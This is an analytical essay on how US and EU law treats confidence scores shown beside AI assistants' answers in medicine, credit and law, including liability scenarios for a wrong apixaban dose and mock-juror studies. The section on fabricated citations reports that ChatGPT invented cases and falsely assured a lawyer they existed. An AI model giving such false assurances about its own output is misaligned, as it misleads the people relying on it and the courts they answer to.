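In the US, software intended for diagnosing or treating disease is normally a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document revised in January, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Software qualifies only if it meets all four of these criteria:

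1. It does not analyze medical images, signals from lab instruments or patterns such as heart tracings.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as patient records, published studies or practice guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to health care professionals without replacing their judgment.
4. It lets those professionals independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

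A dosing assistant that reads only charts, lab results and guidelines should meet the first two criteria, but the third is harder. According to the full text transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a ranked list of options can meet it but a specific diagnosis or treatment directive cannot. When only one option is clinically appropriate, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives just that option, provided it meets the other criteria. The National Law Review points out that the guidance doesn't specify how the FDA will judge whether only one option is appropriate. A dose set by the drug's labeling is a fairly clear case, but a diagnosis often isn't.

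To meet the fourth criterion, software must give a reason for its output. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language who the software is for, what information it uses, and how they built and tested it. It also recommends that the output show the relevant facts about the patient and anything missing or unexpected in the data. The apixaban screen with the three conditions comes close to meeting these recommendations, but "82% confident" provides none of this information.

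One of the FDA's examples suggests that accuracy figures are not enough to meet the fourth criterion. It describes software that recommends follow-up after a mammogram, a decision that isn't urgent. The developer trained the software on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and supplies a summary of its performance. The FDA still considers the software a device because doctors can't tell what information it used, whether the test data resembled their own patients, or which variables influenced the recommendation. If overall accuracy figures can't meet the criterion, an accuracy estimate for a single answer probably can't either.

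A low score could still count as one of the "unknowns" that the FDA wants included in the output. But a message such as "no creatinine result in the last three months" would be more useful, because the doctor would know what is missing.

A developer who displays a score also has more to explain, such as what the percentage measures and how well the score performed in tests. The guidance warns against information overload, so most of this explanation should go behind a link.

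### Percentages beside a diagnosis

Whether a percentage amounts to a risk score depends on the statement it accompanies. A score of 90% next to "the usual dose is 5 mg" is the chance that a statement about a drug is correct. If the statement is "this patient has a blood clot", the score is the chance that the patient has a clot, because the statement is correct only if she has one. The developer may call this confidence in the AI, but a doctor would read it as a probability of disease, and the FDA could too.

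The 2022 version of the guidance said that a risk score or risk probability for a specific disease failed the third criterion. The 2026 version no longer uses the term "risk score", and its examples treat similar predictions differently:

| Prediction | How the FDA treats it |
|---|---|
| Future heart problems, from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test | Does not intend to enforce the device rules |
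| Heart problems in the next 24 hours, from the same data | Regulates it as a device |
| Death or complications within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant | Does not intend to enforce the device rules |
| Death during surgery or the hospital stay, from near real-time measurements | Regulates it as a device |
| Hospital admission for heart failure, from daily measurements such as heart rate | Regulates it as a device |

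Urgency and the type of data seem to matter more than whether the output is a number. A percentage beside a diagnosis is therefore not automatically disqualifying, but it makes the output look more like a specific diagnosis than one option among several. It would be safer to show scores only for statements about drugs, guidelines and studies, and to rank possible diagnoses without percentages.

### Urgent decisions and patient-facing tools

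The FDA says automation bias can lead doctors to follow wrong advice or to miss something because the software didn't prompt them. It says urgency makes this worse because doctors have too little time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore fails the fourth criterion, even if its explanations are good.

Until January, the FDA dealt with urgency under the third criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that moving it to the fourth doesn't change the agency's approach, and criticizes the FDA for still not saying which decisions are "time critical". The guidance also has little scientific support. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that the FDA cites a single aerospace paper from 2004. The experiments with radiologists and physicians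 are better evidence that wrong advice misleads doctors, though they don't show whether urgency makes it worse.

Under the guidance, an assistant intended for emergency medical decisions is a medical device whether or not it shows a confidence score. Emergency doctors have the least time to read a reason and might welcome a quick number instead, but a developer can't use a score to make up for that lack of time.

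The same is true of software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers, since the exemption covers only tools for professionals. One of the FDA's examples is an app that calculates insulin doses for people with diabetes. Under separate policies, the agency chooses not to enforce the device rules for some of these tools. Showing patients a confidence score doesn't change whether the software is a device, but the developer may have to justify the score as part of the device.

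A second FDA document, published in January 2025, covers AI that is already a medical device. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says it encourages clear labeling of what the AI does, its limits and how to use it. *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026) still called it a draft in May 2026. A displayed percentage is part of a device's output, so a developer should expect to have to show that the percentage is accurate and that users understand it.

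When a developer refits the percentages after a model update, the device changes and may require another FDA review. The FDA can approve planned changes in advance under a "predetermined change control plan", which could cover regular refitting.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts its main safety duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including AI that assesses people's creditworthiness and AI in many medical devices. A law firm's research assistant is normally not high-risk, but a similar tool for judges can be.

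Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be clear enough for the organization using it to interpret its output. The system's instructions must state how accurate it is, how the provider measured this and what could reduce its accuracy. These are facts about the system as a whole, so Article 13 does not require a score for each answer.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight by people who can interpret the output correctly, remain aware of automation bias and overrule the system. A confidence score would help if it led a loan officer to check doubtful cases, but it would weaken oversight if she accepted every output scored above 90% without reading it. A provider that presents its score as an oversight measure should therefore test how users respond to it.

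The EU postponed both articles in July. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amending regulation, and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* summarizes the new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit assessment.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products covered by Annex I, including medical devices.

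Articles 13 and 14 may apply only in part to medical devices. The European Commission has until August 2027 to identify where product law already gives equal or better protection, and it can limit the AI Act's requirements there. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the EU considered moving all such products into a separate regime but did so only for machinery.

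Adding a score later could also bring an older system under the new rules. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are generally covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Suppose a bank launches a credit assistant in early 2027 and adds scores in 2028. Showing the score beside the text might not count as a significant change, but using it to decide which applications a person reviews probably would, because that changes how the bank makes decisions.

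Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III to make a decision about them. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects on the person, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Reporting that the AI was "90% confident" does neither, but if the score determined whether a loan officer looked at an application, the deployer should include it in the explanation because it was part of the AI's role.

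Article 86 doesn't cover medical devices that are high-risk only under Annex I, so a patient who gets a wrong dose usually couldn't invoke that article.

The July amendments don't postpone Article 86, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply to Annex III until December 2027. A lender could argue that nobody can use the Article 86 right to an explanation before then, and the amendments don't address this argument. Even so, data protection law already requires lenders to explain automated decisions.

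### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions about them. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this means (Case C-203/22).

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and said it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. According to the Austrian court, this information suggested her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the refusal.

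The Court ruled that a company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and in a form the person can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A bank therefore couldn't meet this duty by publishing its probe's weights. The Court said it might be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

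A bank could test which facts change a language model's recommendation by varying one at a time. Suppose its assistant recommends refusing an applicant who earns €2,000 a month. The bank reruns the application with other incomes, several times each because the model's answers can vary, and finds that the assistant recommends approval at about €2,300 or more. The applicant can check that figure against her payslip or apply again when she earns more. A score showing that the assistant was 90% confident in the refusal would not help her do either.

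A score can also affect whether the right applies. Suppose the bank sends out refusals automatically when the score is above 90% and passes the rest to a loan officer. If 700 of 1,000 refusals have scores above 90%, software alone has decided those cases, and the applicants can ask for an explanation and contest the decision.

Sending all 1,000 to the loan officer might not change this if she approves every high-scoring refusal without reading it. In a 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it. SCHUFA's scores predicted whether people would repay, while probe scores predict whether an AI's answer is right, so it is uncertain whether the ruling covers them. A bank should still record how often its staff overrule high-scoring recommendations, because that would be its best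 evidence of real human review.

Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a bank that keeps scores must also explain the process that actually led to the result. If the screen shows "high confidence" but the software acts on a different internal score, an explanation based on the screen would be wrong. The bank can't refuse to explain simply by calling the probe a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the bank's interests against the applicant's. A score stored with a named person's application may also be personal data that the person can ask to see.

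### Reasons for refusing credit in the US

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B entitle applicants who are refused credit to specific reasons for the refusal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau restated in a 2023 circular that these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored." Telling an applicant only that she failed to reach a qualifying score on the lender's credit scoring system does not satisfy Regulation B. A probe score would be an even worse reason because it describes the AI model rather than the applicant.

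Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that refuses credit because of a credit score from a consumer report must disclose that score and the main factors that lowered it. A credit score predicts how a person will handle debt. If the lender also printed "90% confident" in the letter, the applicant could easily confuse the credit score with the AI model's confidence score.

The words "actually considered" create a problem for any lender that lets a language model write its reasons for refusing credit. Suppose the model recommends refusal and gives high debt as the reason. When the lender lowers the debt figure and reruns the application, the recommendation stays the same, but it changes when the lender enters a longer employment history. A refusal letter citing debt would then give the wrong reason. A probe trained to predict whether recommendations are correct would not detect this,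 because the refusal itself might be correct.

The CFPB withdrew the 2023 circular in May 2025, according to Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025). The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) describes the withdrawals as "not necessarily final". The circular only interpreted the law and Regulation B, which still require specific reasons.

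The CFPB may since have issued a replacement. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) reports a Circular 2026-03 from May, which says that lenders remain responsible for accurate reasons even if they can't interpret their own models. But its number and subject closely resemble those of Circular 2022-03, which PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists as withdrawn. A lender should therefore look for the new circular itself before citing it, though the duty to give accurate reasons doesn't depend on it.

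### Bank guidance on testing models

For fifteen years, US banks tested their statistical models under guidance known as SR 11-7. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates, and it excludes simple arithmetic. Running a basic probe takes only simple arithmetic, but a developer sets its weights by statistical fitting, so a probe probably counts as a model.

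A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI but keeps other AI in scope. It doesn't address probes, which are classifiers that read a generative model's activations. A bank could argue that the probe is part of the assistant and therefore excluded. The opposite argument seems stronger, because the probe writes no text and only turns numbers into an estimate. If that argument is right, a bank that adds a score is adding a model that the guidance covers, even though it doesn't cover the assistant alone.

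The extra burden should be modest. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators say they won't criticize a bank just for not following it, though they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management. The rules may also change, because the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the other two regulators, announced plans to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative AI.

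For a probe, the guidance's three parts of validation would involve roughly the following:

- **Conceptual soundness:** reviewing the choice of labels, layer and training questions, and comparing the probe with simpler scores.
- **Outcomes analysis:** checking the score against marked answers, separately for each topic and score band.
- **Ongoing monitoring:** repeating those checks as the bank's products, customers or assistant change.

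Under the guidance, people with enough independence and authority to demand changes should question the results. The guidance also warns that a sound model becomes risky when a bank misuses it, for example by testing a probe on questions about fees but displaying its scores beside answers about tax. It also asks banks to consider how models depend on each other. A probe that reads the assistant's own activations depends on the assistant, so its score is not an independent second opinion.

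Even when a bank buys the score from a vendor, the guidance expects it to check that the product works, while acknowledging that vendors may withhold their code and data. The bank can do much of this checking without access to the activations if it has the answers, the scores and people who can mark the answers right or wrong.

### Lawyers' duty to verify

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024, applies existing ethics rules to generative AI. It is advisory, since each state sets its own binding rules for lawyers. It says lawyers have to verify AI output, and that how much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task, but it doesn't ask for a confidence score.

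The opinion gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarize many contracts. If she has checked the tool's summaries against a smaller set of the contracts and found them accurate, she doesn't necessarily have to read the rest. But if she checks 50 randomly chosen summaries and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 6%. A probe's score could help her choose which other contracts to read, and the opinion leaves room for this.

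The opinion gives lawyers less discretion over court filings. They must review AI output, including the legal analysis and citations, and correct any errors before submitting it. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in US federal court also certifies, based on a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have support. A score of "97% confident" beside a citation suggests that the case probably exists, but the lawyer still has to read the case to find out whether it supports the argument.

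Some judges have set stricter rules. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, required lawyers to certify that a person would check any AI-written text against print reporters or traditional legal databases, so a confidence score could not replace that check. The federal appeals court for the region considered a similar requirement but rejected it in 2024. Lawyers therefore have to look up the rules of each court and judge.

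A law firm's managers also have to supervise how staff use AI. If they let staff skip checks on citations scored above 95%, they would be answerable for that cutoff and would need evidence that it is safe for the firm's own work. Opinion 512 says lawyers may have to consult a client when AI output will influence a significant decision in the case. That consultation could include explaining what a displayed score measures.

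A federal rule proposed in August 2025 would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness to meet the reliability standard for expert testimony. A lawyer who offered an assistant's answer and its score as evidence in this way would then have to show that the method was reliable for that kind of question.

### Comparing the rules

The last column of the table includes several inferences that regulators and courts have not confirmed.

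| Rules | Do they require a score? | Does a score count as an explanation? | Could showing a score add duties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on decision support | No | No. Clinicians need the basis for the recommendation | Yes. The developer has to explain it, and a percentage beside a diagnosis may help make the software a device |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | No, but the instructions must state the system's accuracy | No | Yes. The instructions have to cover it, and adding it later may bring an older system under the rules |
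| AI Act, Article 86 | No | No | Yes, if the score affected the decision |
| GDPR, after the Dun & Bradstreet ruling | No | No | Yes. Relying on it may make a decision automated, and people may be able to ask for stored scores |
| US rules on refusing credit | No, though lenders sometimes have to disclose a credit score | No | Only if the score affected the decision |
| US bank guidance on models | No | No. It may be a model that needs validation | Yes, but the guidance is not enforceable |
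| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | No | No. It does not replace verification | Yes. Lawyers have to understand its limits and supervise staff who rely on it |

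## Who is liable when a displayed score misleads

Complying with these rules does not settle who is liable when a wrong answer injures a patient. No reported court decision in medicine, law or finance seems to have depended on a confidence score displayed beside an AI's answer, so lawyers have to argue from general rules and from cases about other scores. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a software-generated score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, but required written warnings about its limits. That score predicted a person's behavior, as a credit score does, rather than whether an AI's answer was correct.

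Suppose a hospital doctor asks an AI assistant what dose of apixaban to give an 84-year-old man who weighs 55 kg. His age and weight together call for 2.5 mg twice a day. The assistant answers 5 mg, the doctor prescribes it, and the patient has a serious bleed. The four versions below differ only in what happened to the score. In each, the patient has to prove that the lower dose would probably have prevented the bleed, which can be difficult because people also bleed on the correct dose.

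### What the patient has to prove

These are the main claims under US law, which varies from state to state:

| Claim | What the patient has to prove | Largely settled | Still argued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Somebody took less care than a reasonable person in their position would | Doctors owe patients reasonable care, and hospitals answer for their employees' negligence | Whether a careful doctor may rely on a high score or must act on a low one |
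| Failure to warn | The vendor knew or should have known of a danger and gave no adequate warning | Makers of prescription drugs and devices usually have to warn the doctor, not the patient | Whether a low score on one answer counts as knowing of a danger |
| Misrepresentation | Somebody made a false statement, and another person reasonably relied on it | Careless false statements that lead to injury can create liability | What a percentage says about a single answer |
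| Product defect | The product was unreasonably dangerous | The rules cover physical goods | Whether software is a product, and whether wrong advice is a defect in it |

US courts have been reluctant to treat information as a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim against the publisher of a mushroom guide by two readers who had relied on it and eaten poisonous mushrooms. But in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in its replies. If an AI model recommends a wrong dose, the error resembles the one in the mushroom guide, while a badly calibrated score or a missing warning looks more like a design flaw. Adding a score could therefore give an injured patient a product liability claim that the wrong dose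 alone might not support.

### The score was high and the doctor followed it

Even if the screen showed "95% confident", the doctor is still responsible for the prescription, and she could have checked the dose in the drug's labeling within a minute. The score helps her defense only as evidence that a careful doctor might have relied on it. That defense is stronger if the hospital had tested the score on dosing questions and told staff when they could trust it.

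Legal scholars disagree about how the standard of care will change. Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in 2019 that current law mostly protects doctors who give standard care, whatever an AI recommends. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argued the same year that if AI becomes clearly better than doctors at diagnosis, malpractice law may require doctors to use it. The first argument weakens the doctor's defense here, because the standard dose was 2.5 mg.

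The hospital is liable for the doctor's negligence if she is its employee, though many US hospital doctors are independent contractors. The hospital could also be negligent itself, for instance if it bought the score without testing it or stopped checking random samples.

A misrepresentation claim against the vendor depends on how many other answers in the same score band were wrong. If the label is accurate, about 10 of every 200 answers marked 95% are wrong, so one wrong dose does not prove the label false. If an audit had found 40 wrong answers among 200, the label should have read about 80%. A vendor that knew this and kept showing 95% could also face a fraud claim. The same audit would support a failure-to-warn claim, as would evidence that the vendor displayed scores on a kind of question for which it had never tested them.

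A doctor or hospital could misrepresent the score by telling the patient that the software was "95% sure this is safe". A tool for patients or customers gives its output directly to the person relying on it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about refunds. The tribunal did not expect him to check the chatbot's answer against another page of the airline's website. The decision does not bind other courts, but a bank whose chatbot adds "95% confident" to a wrong answer would have trouble arguing that the customer should have doubted it.

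### The score was low and the doctor ignored it

A displayed score of 40% would be the worst scenario for the doctor, because the hospital's records may show that she saw a warning just before prescribing. Ignoring it would still not automatically be negligent. If most of the assistant's warnings turn out to be false alarms, a careful doctor might dismiss one, though she would need a reason for choosing 5 mg. The patient could also claim that she should have told him about the low score, but it is unsettled whether doctors have to disclose such information.

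The hospital's own liability depends on what it expected the clinician to do with the warning. If it gave her 50 warnings a shift and no time to check them, the patient could argue that the hospital caused the mistake.

The vendor has a good defense to misrepresentation and failure to warn, since it displayed an accurate score and the doctor saw it. Its position is weaker under product law, because the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential statement of US law, requires a manufacturer to remove a danger by design where it reasonably can, even if it has given a warning. The patient could therefore argue that software that scored its own answer at 40% should not have displayed a dose. The vendor could reply that clinicians in an experiment by Jabbour's team missed more needed treatments when the software withheld its predictions.

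### The score was low and the vendor hid it

Here the software computed a confidence score of 40%, stored it and showed only the dose. The doctor saw no warning, so the claim against her is that she didn't check the dose. The hospital is in a similar position, but it might share the blame for the missing warning if it asked the vendor to switch the score off, perhaps to reduce interruptions.

The vendor faces the most legal risk when it hides a low score, because the patient can show a jury a stored number that pointed to the error. The vendor would answer that a low score is weak evidence of a mistake, since most of the answers Capital One's system withheld were right. The vendor might also have hidden the score because it had not tested the probe on this kind of question, which is a sensible reason if it recorded the decision at the time.

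A half-truth can be misrepresentation, though silence alone usually is not. If the vendor advertised that its assistant flags doubtful doses, or showed scores only when they were high, the doctor could reasonably have taken the missing warning as approval.

### No score was computed

The patient then has the ordinary claims against the doctor and hospital for a wrong prescription. The vendor made no statement about confidence, so the patient would have to argue that a careful vendor would have built a score.

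Following the industry's usual practice is not a complete defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable because their tugs lacked working radios, which would have received storm warnings, even though few tugs carried them. But the patient would also have to show that a probe would have given this dose a low score and that the doctor would have acted on it. The vendor's lawyers would point out that in experiments so far, displayed scores often changed how much people trusted an answer without making their decisions more accurate. The patient's case would be stronger if several competing assistants displayed scores and a trial showed that those scores prevented dosing errors.

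### How mock jurors judge a doctor who disagreed with an AI

In the US, a jury would decide many of these questions. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested how jurors might judge a radiologist in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, 1,334 US adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Each person saw one of five versions:

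- The hospital used no AI.
- The AI missed the abnormality too.
- The AI missed it too, and participants learned its false omission rate, the share of scans it calls clear that contain an abnormality.
- The AI found the abnormality.
- The AI found it, and participants learned its false discovery rate, the share of its alarms that are false.

AZmed, which sells radiology AI, reports that 72.9% of participants judged against the radiologist when the AI had found an abnormality the radiologist missed. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* explains that participants sided with the patient more often in this situation than when the hospital used no AI. When the AI also missed the abnormality, its use made no clear difference to their judgments. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study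 finds* (2025), Bernstein warns that missing something an AI has found could be legally worse than missing it without AI.

Learning the error rates made participants more lenient toward the radiologist, as AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* also reports. If half of an AI's alarms are false, dismissing one looks less careless. A doctor who overrode a low score would want the error rates for her own hospital, but she could use them only if someone had collected them.

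The team's second experiment, described in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, tested whether the radiologist's own behavior affected judgments of liability. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old with a suspected stroke. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, and a clot-dissolving drug then made the bleeding worse. Nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when he or she had looked at the scan once, compared with 53% when there had been two looks, although the patient was harmed equally in both cases. A screen on which the doctor enters her own dose first, then reconsiders it beside the assistant's, would create a similar record of care, which could protect her in court even if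 it did nothing for patients.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) studied treatment advice, which is closer to the apixaban case. In the study, 2,000 US adults each read a scenario in which an AI recommended standard or nonstandard care, a doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Accepting advice to give standard care reduced the doctor's perceived liability. Rejecting advice to give nonstandard care did not protect the doctor in the same way. An AI's support may therefore help a doctor who gives the usual dose, but it is unlikely to protect a doctor who gives an unusual one.

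Real jurors might also judge a missed warning more harshly because they already know the outcome. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how hard it is to excuse a missed abnormality once somebody has pointed it out to a jury. A confidence score of 40% printed beside the wrong dose would be even easier to see. But participants in these experiments read short written cases without a trial's expert witnesses, judge's instructions or jury discussion, and none of them saw a confidence score.

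### What courts have done about fabricated citations

US courts have already dealt with lawyers who relied on a tool's assurance. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer filed a brief with cases that ChatGPT had invented. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it replied that the case existed and was available in the major legal databases. The judge fined him, a colleague and their firm a total of $5,000, partly because they stood by the cases after others had questioned them.

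Courts have not excused lawyers for relying on specialized tools either. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), eight of the nine cases cited in a filing did not exist. One lawyer had gotten them from his firm's in-house AI platform. The judge fined him $3,000, removed him from the case, and fined two colleagues $1,000 each for signing the filing without checking it. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), lawyers used AI tools, including some made for legal research. About nine of the 27 citations in their brief were wrong, and a court-appointed special master ordered two law firms to pay about $31,100.

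None of these tools displayed a percentage, but a lawyer who said a citation was marked 97% would be making much the same excuse as the one in *Mata*. A judge might take a high score as evidence that the lawyer acted honestly and reduce the penalty, but the lawyer would still have had to make the check that court rules and ABA Opinion 512 already require. These penalties enforce duties to the court, so a client who lost a case because of an invented citation would have to sue separately for malpractice and prove that the citation affected the result.

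### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Patients in the EU will soon find it easier to bring claims against the vendor. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even if they were not careless, and it expressly treats software as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected from 9 December in the original text.

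Older assistants stay under the old rules until they undergo a substantial modification. An update could bring an assistant under the new rules if it changes the assistant's purpose or performance in a way the vendor had not foreseen and also increases the risk. Retraining the model might do this. Adding a score that leads doctors to check less might too, although no court has considered the question.

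In the Directive's recitals, which set out its purpose, the European Union says that the Directive applies to AI systems running in the cloud but that information is not a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper column was not a defective product even though it wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A vendor could argue that a wrong dose is also just information. The patient could reply that the software generated the dose while running, and that according to the recitals software can cause damage in this way. The patient's argument seems stronger, because otherwise the Directive would hardly apply to AI that gives advice.

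The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so a client who loses a lawsuit or an investor who follows bad advice has to rely on contract or negligence law. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out the same gap for AI agents that handle money, and reports that JPMorgan's clients bear the losses its AI agent causes.

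A hospital can also be a manufacturer, because the Directive's definition includes anyone who puts their own name on a product or develops one for their own use. A hospital that runs an open-weight model with its own probe could therefore be liable for a defect even if it was not careless.

Applied to the wrong dose, the rules would probably work like this:

| Version | Relevant rule | Likely effect |
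|---|---|---|
| High score, followed | Courts consider how the vendor presents the product, and whether a safety product fails at its purpose | "95% confident" raises the safety people can expect, and a vendor that sells the score as a safeguard has to answer for its failures |
| Low score, ignored | A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a third party's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes | The vendor may owe the patient full compensation even if the doctor was careless too |
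| Low score, hidden | Courts can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence | The patient may obtain the score |
| No score | A product is not defective just because a better one exists | A competitor's score does not prove a defect |

The patient still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but courts must presume a defect if the vendor fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, courts must also presume a defect or a causal link once the patient shows that it is likely. According to the recitals, the patient does not have to explain how the AI works. The vendor can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

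Vendors have a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. A court would consider the most advanced accessible knowledge, not only what the vendor knew. Published studies already show that probes can fail on new topics and wording, so a vendor would struggle to argue that such a failure was undiscoverable. Germany is keeping this defense, but Finland's draft law leaves it out, according to Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*.

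Member states have to adopt national laws by 9 December, and many will miss the deadline. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), published less than four months before the deadline, counted three countries that had adopted laws (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany has since passed its law, which will apply from 9 December according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). Sweden's new rules were due to start on 1 January 2027 under the proposal described in Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline.

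A directive does not create duties for private companies until a country puts it into national law. A patient injured in Austria in January could not sue the vendor under the Directive itself, although Austrian courts would have to interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible. The patient might also have a claim against the state for missing the deadline.

The Directive does not harmonize fault-based claims, such as negligence. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, and lawmakers were divided over reviving such rules in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

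### Stored scores as evidence

*Radiologist burnout* notes that some hospitals already keep AI findings permanently with the scans in their image archives. In a US lawsuit, the patient could ask for stored scores and the audit results behind them, as long as they are relevant and the request is proportionate to the case. Many states protect a hospital's internal quality reviews from such requests, but that protection may not cover a score that software records during ordinary care.

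A vendor that expects a lawsuit has to preserve relevant data. In federal court, if it deletes scores to keep them from the patient, the judge can tell the jury to presume the scores were unfavorable to the vendor. Courts can also override a company's normal deletion schedule. In May 2025, a federal judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs it would otherwise have deleted.

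The Directive gives EU patients a similar right once they have shown that their claim is plausible. Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and protect trade secrets. Under the recitals, evidence can include new documents that the defendant must compile from what it already has. Freeman and colleagues explain that Denmark's draft law expressly allows such orders, but Finland's limits them to how the company presents existing evidence. A table of past scores and outcomes would be a compilation, but running a new probe on an old answer probably would not, because it would produce new evidence.

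This gives vendors a reason not to compute scores, or to delete them quickly. Whether that would save money depends on how many injuries the scores prevent. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 wrong doses a year, each with a 1% chance of leading to a lawsuit, and patients win 40% of those lawsuits and receive $500,000 each. Without scores, the vendor expects to pay:

10 × 0.40 × $500,000 = $2 million

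Now suppose the vendor displays low scores on 600 of the wrong doses, and doctors correct 240 of them. That leaves 760 wrong doses and 7.6 lawsuits. The stored scores may help patients win more often, but the vendor pays less than $2 million unless patients win more than 53% of the time. If doctors correct only 60 of the doses, 9.4 lawsuits remain and that threshold falls to 43%, so a small rise in patients' win rate would make the scores lose the vendor money. Vendors therefore have the strongest reason not to compute scores when the scores don't change what doctors do.

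Storing scores but hiding them is the worst option for the vendor in this example, because it still faces all ten lawsuits and the patients have better evidence. Deleting the scores would eliminate some of that evidence, but it would also destroy the vendor's proof that its 95% band was accurate and deprive doctors of the error rates that made mock jurors more lenient.

The law only partly counters the incentive not to keep scores. Under the Directive, courts presume a defect if a product lacks logging that the law requires, and the AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically. Neither requires a vendor to compute a probe score or keep one. A hospital can require both in its contract, and can also require the vendor to keep the model version, the displayed answer and the results of each audit. The vendor should keep these records for as long as a patient can sue. Under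 the Directive, that is normally up to ten years after the product reached the market, and up to 25 if the injury takes a long time to appear.
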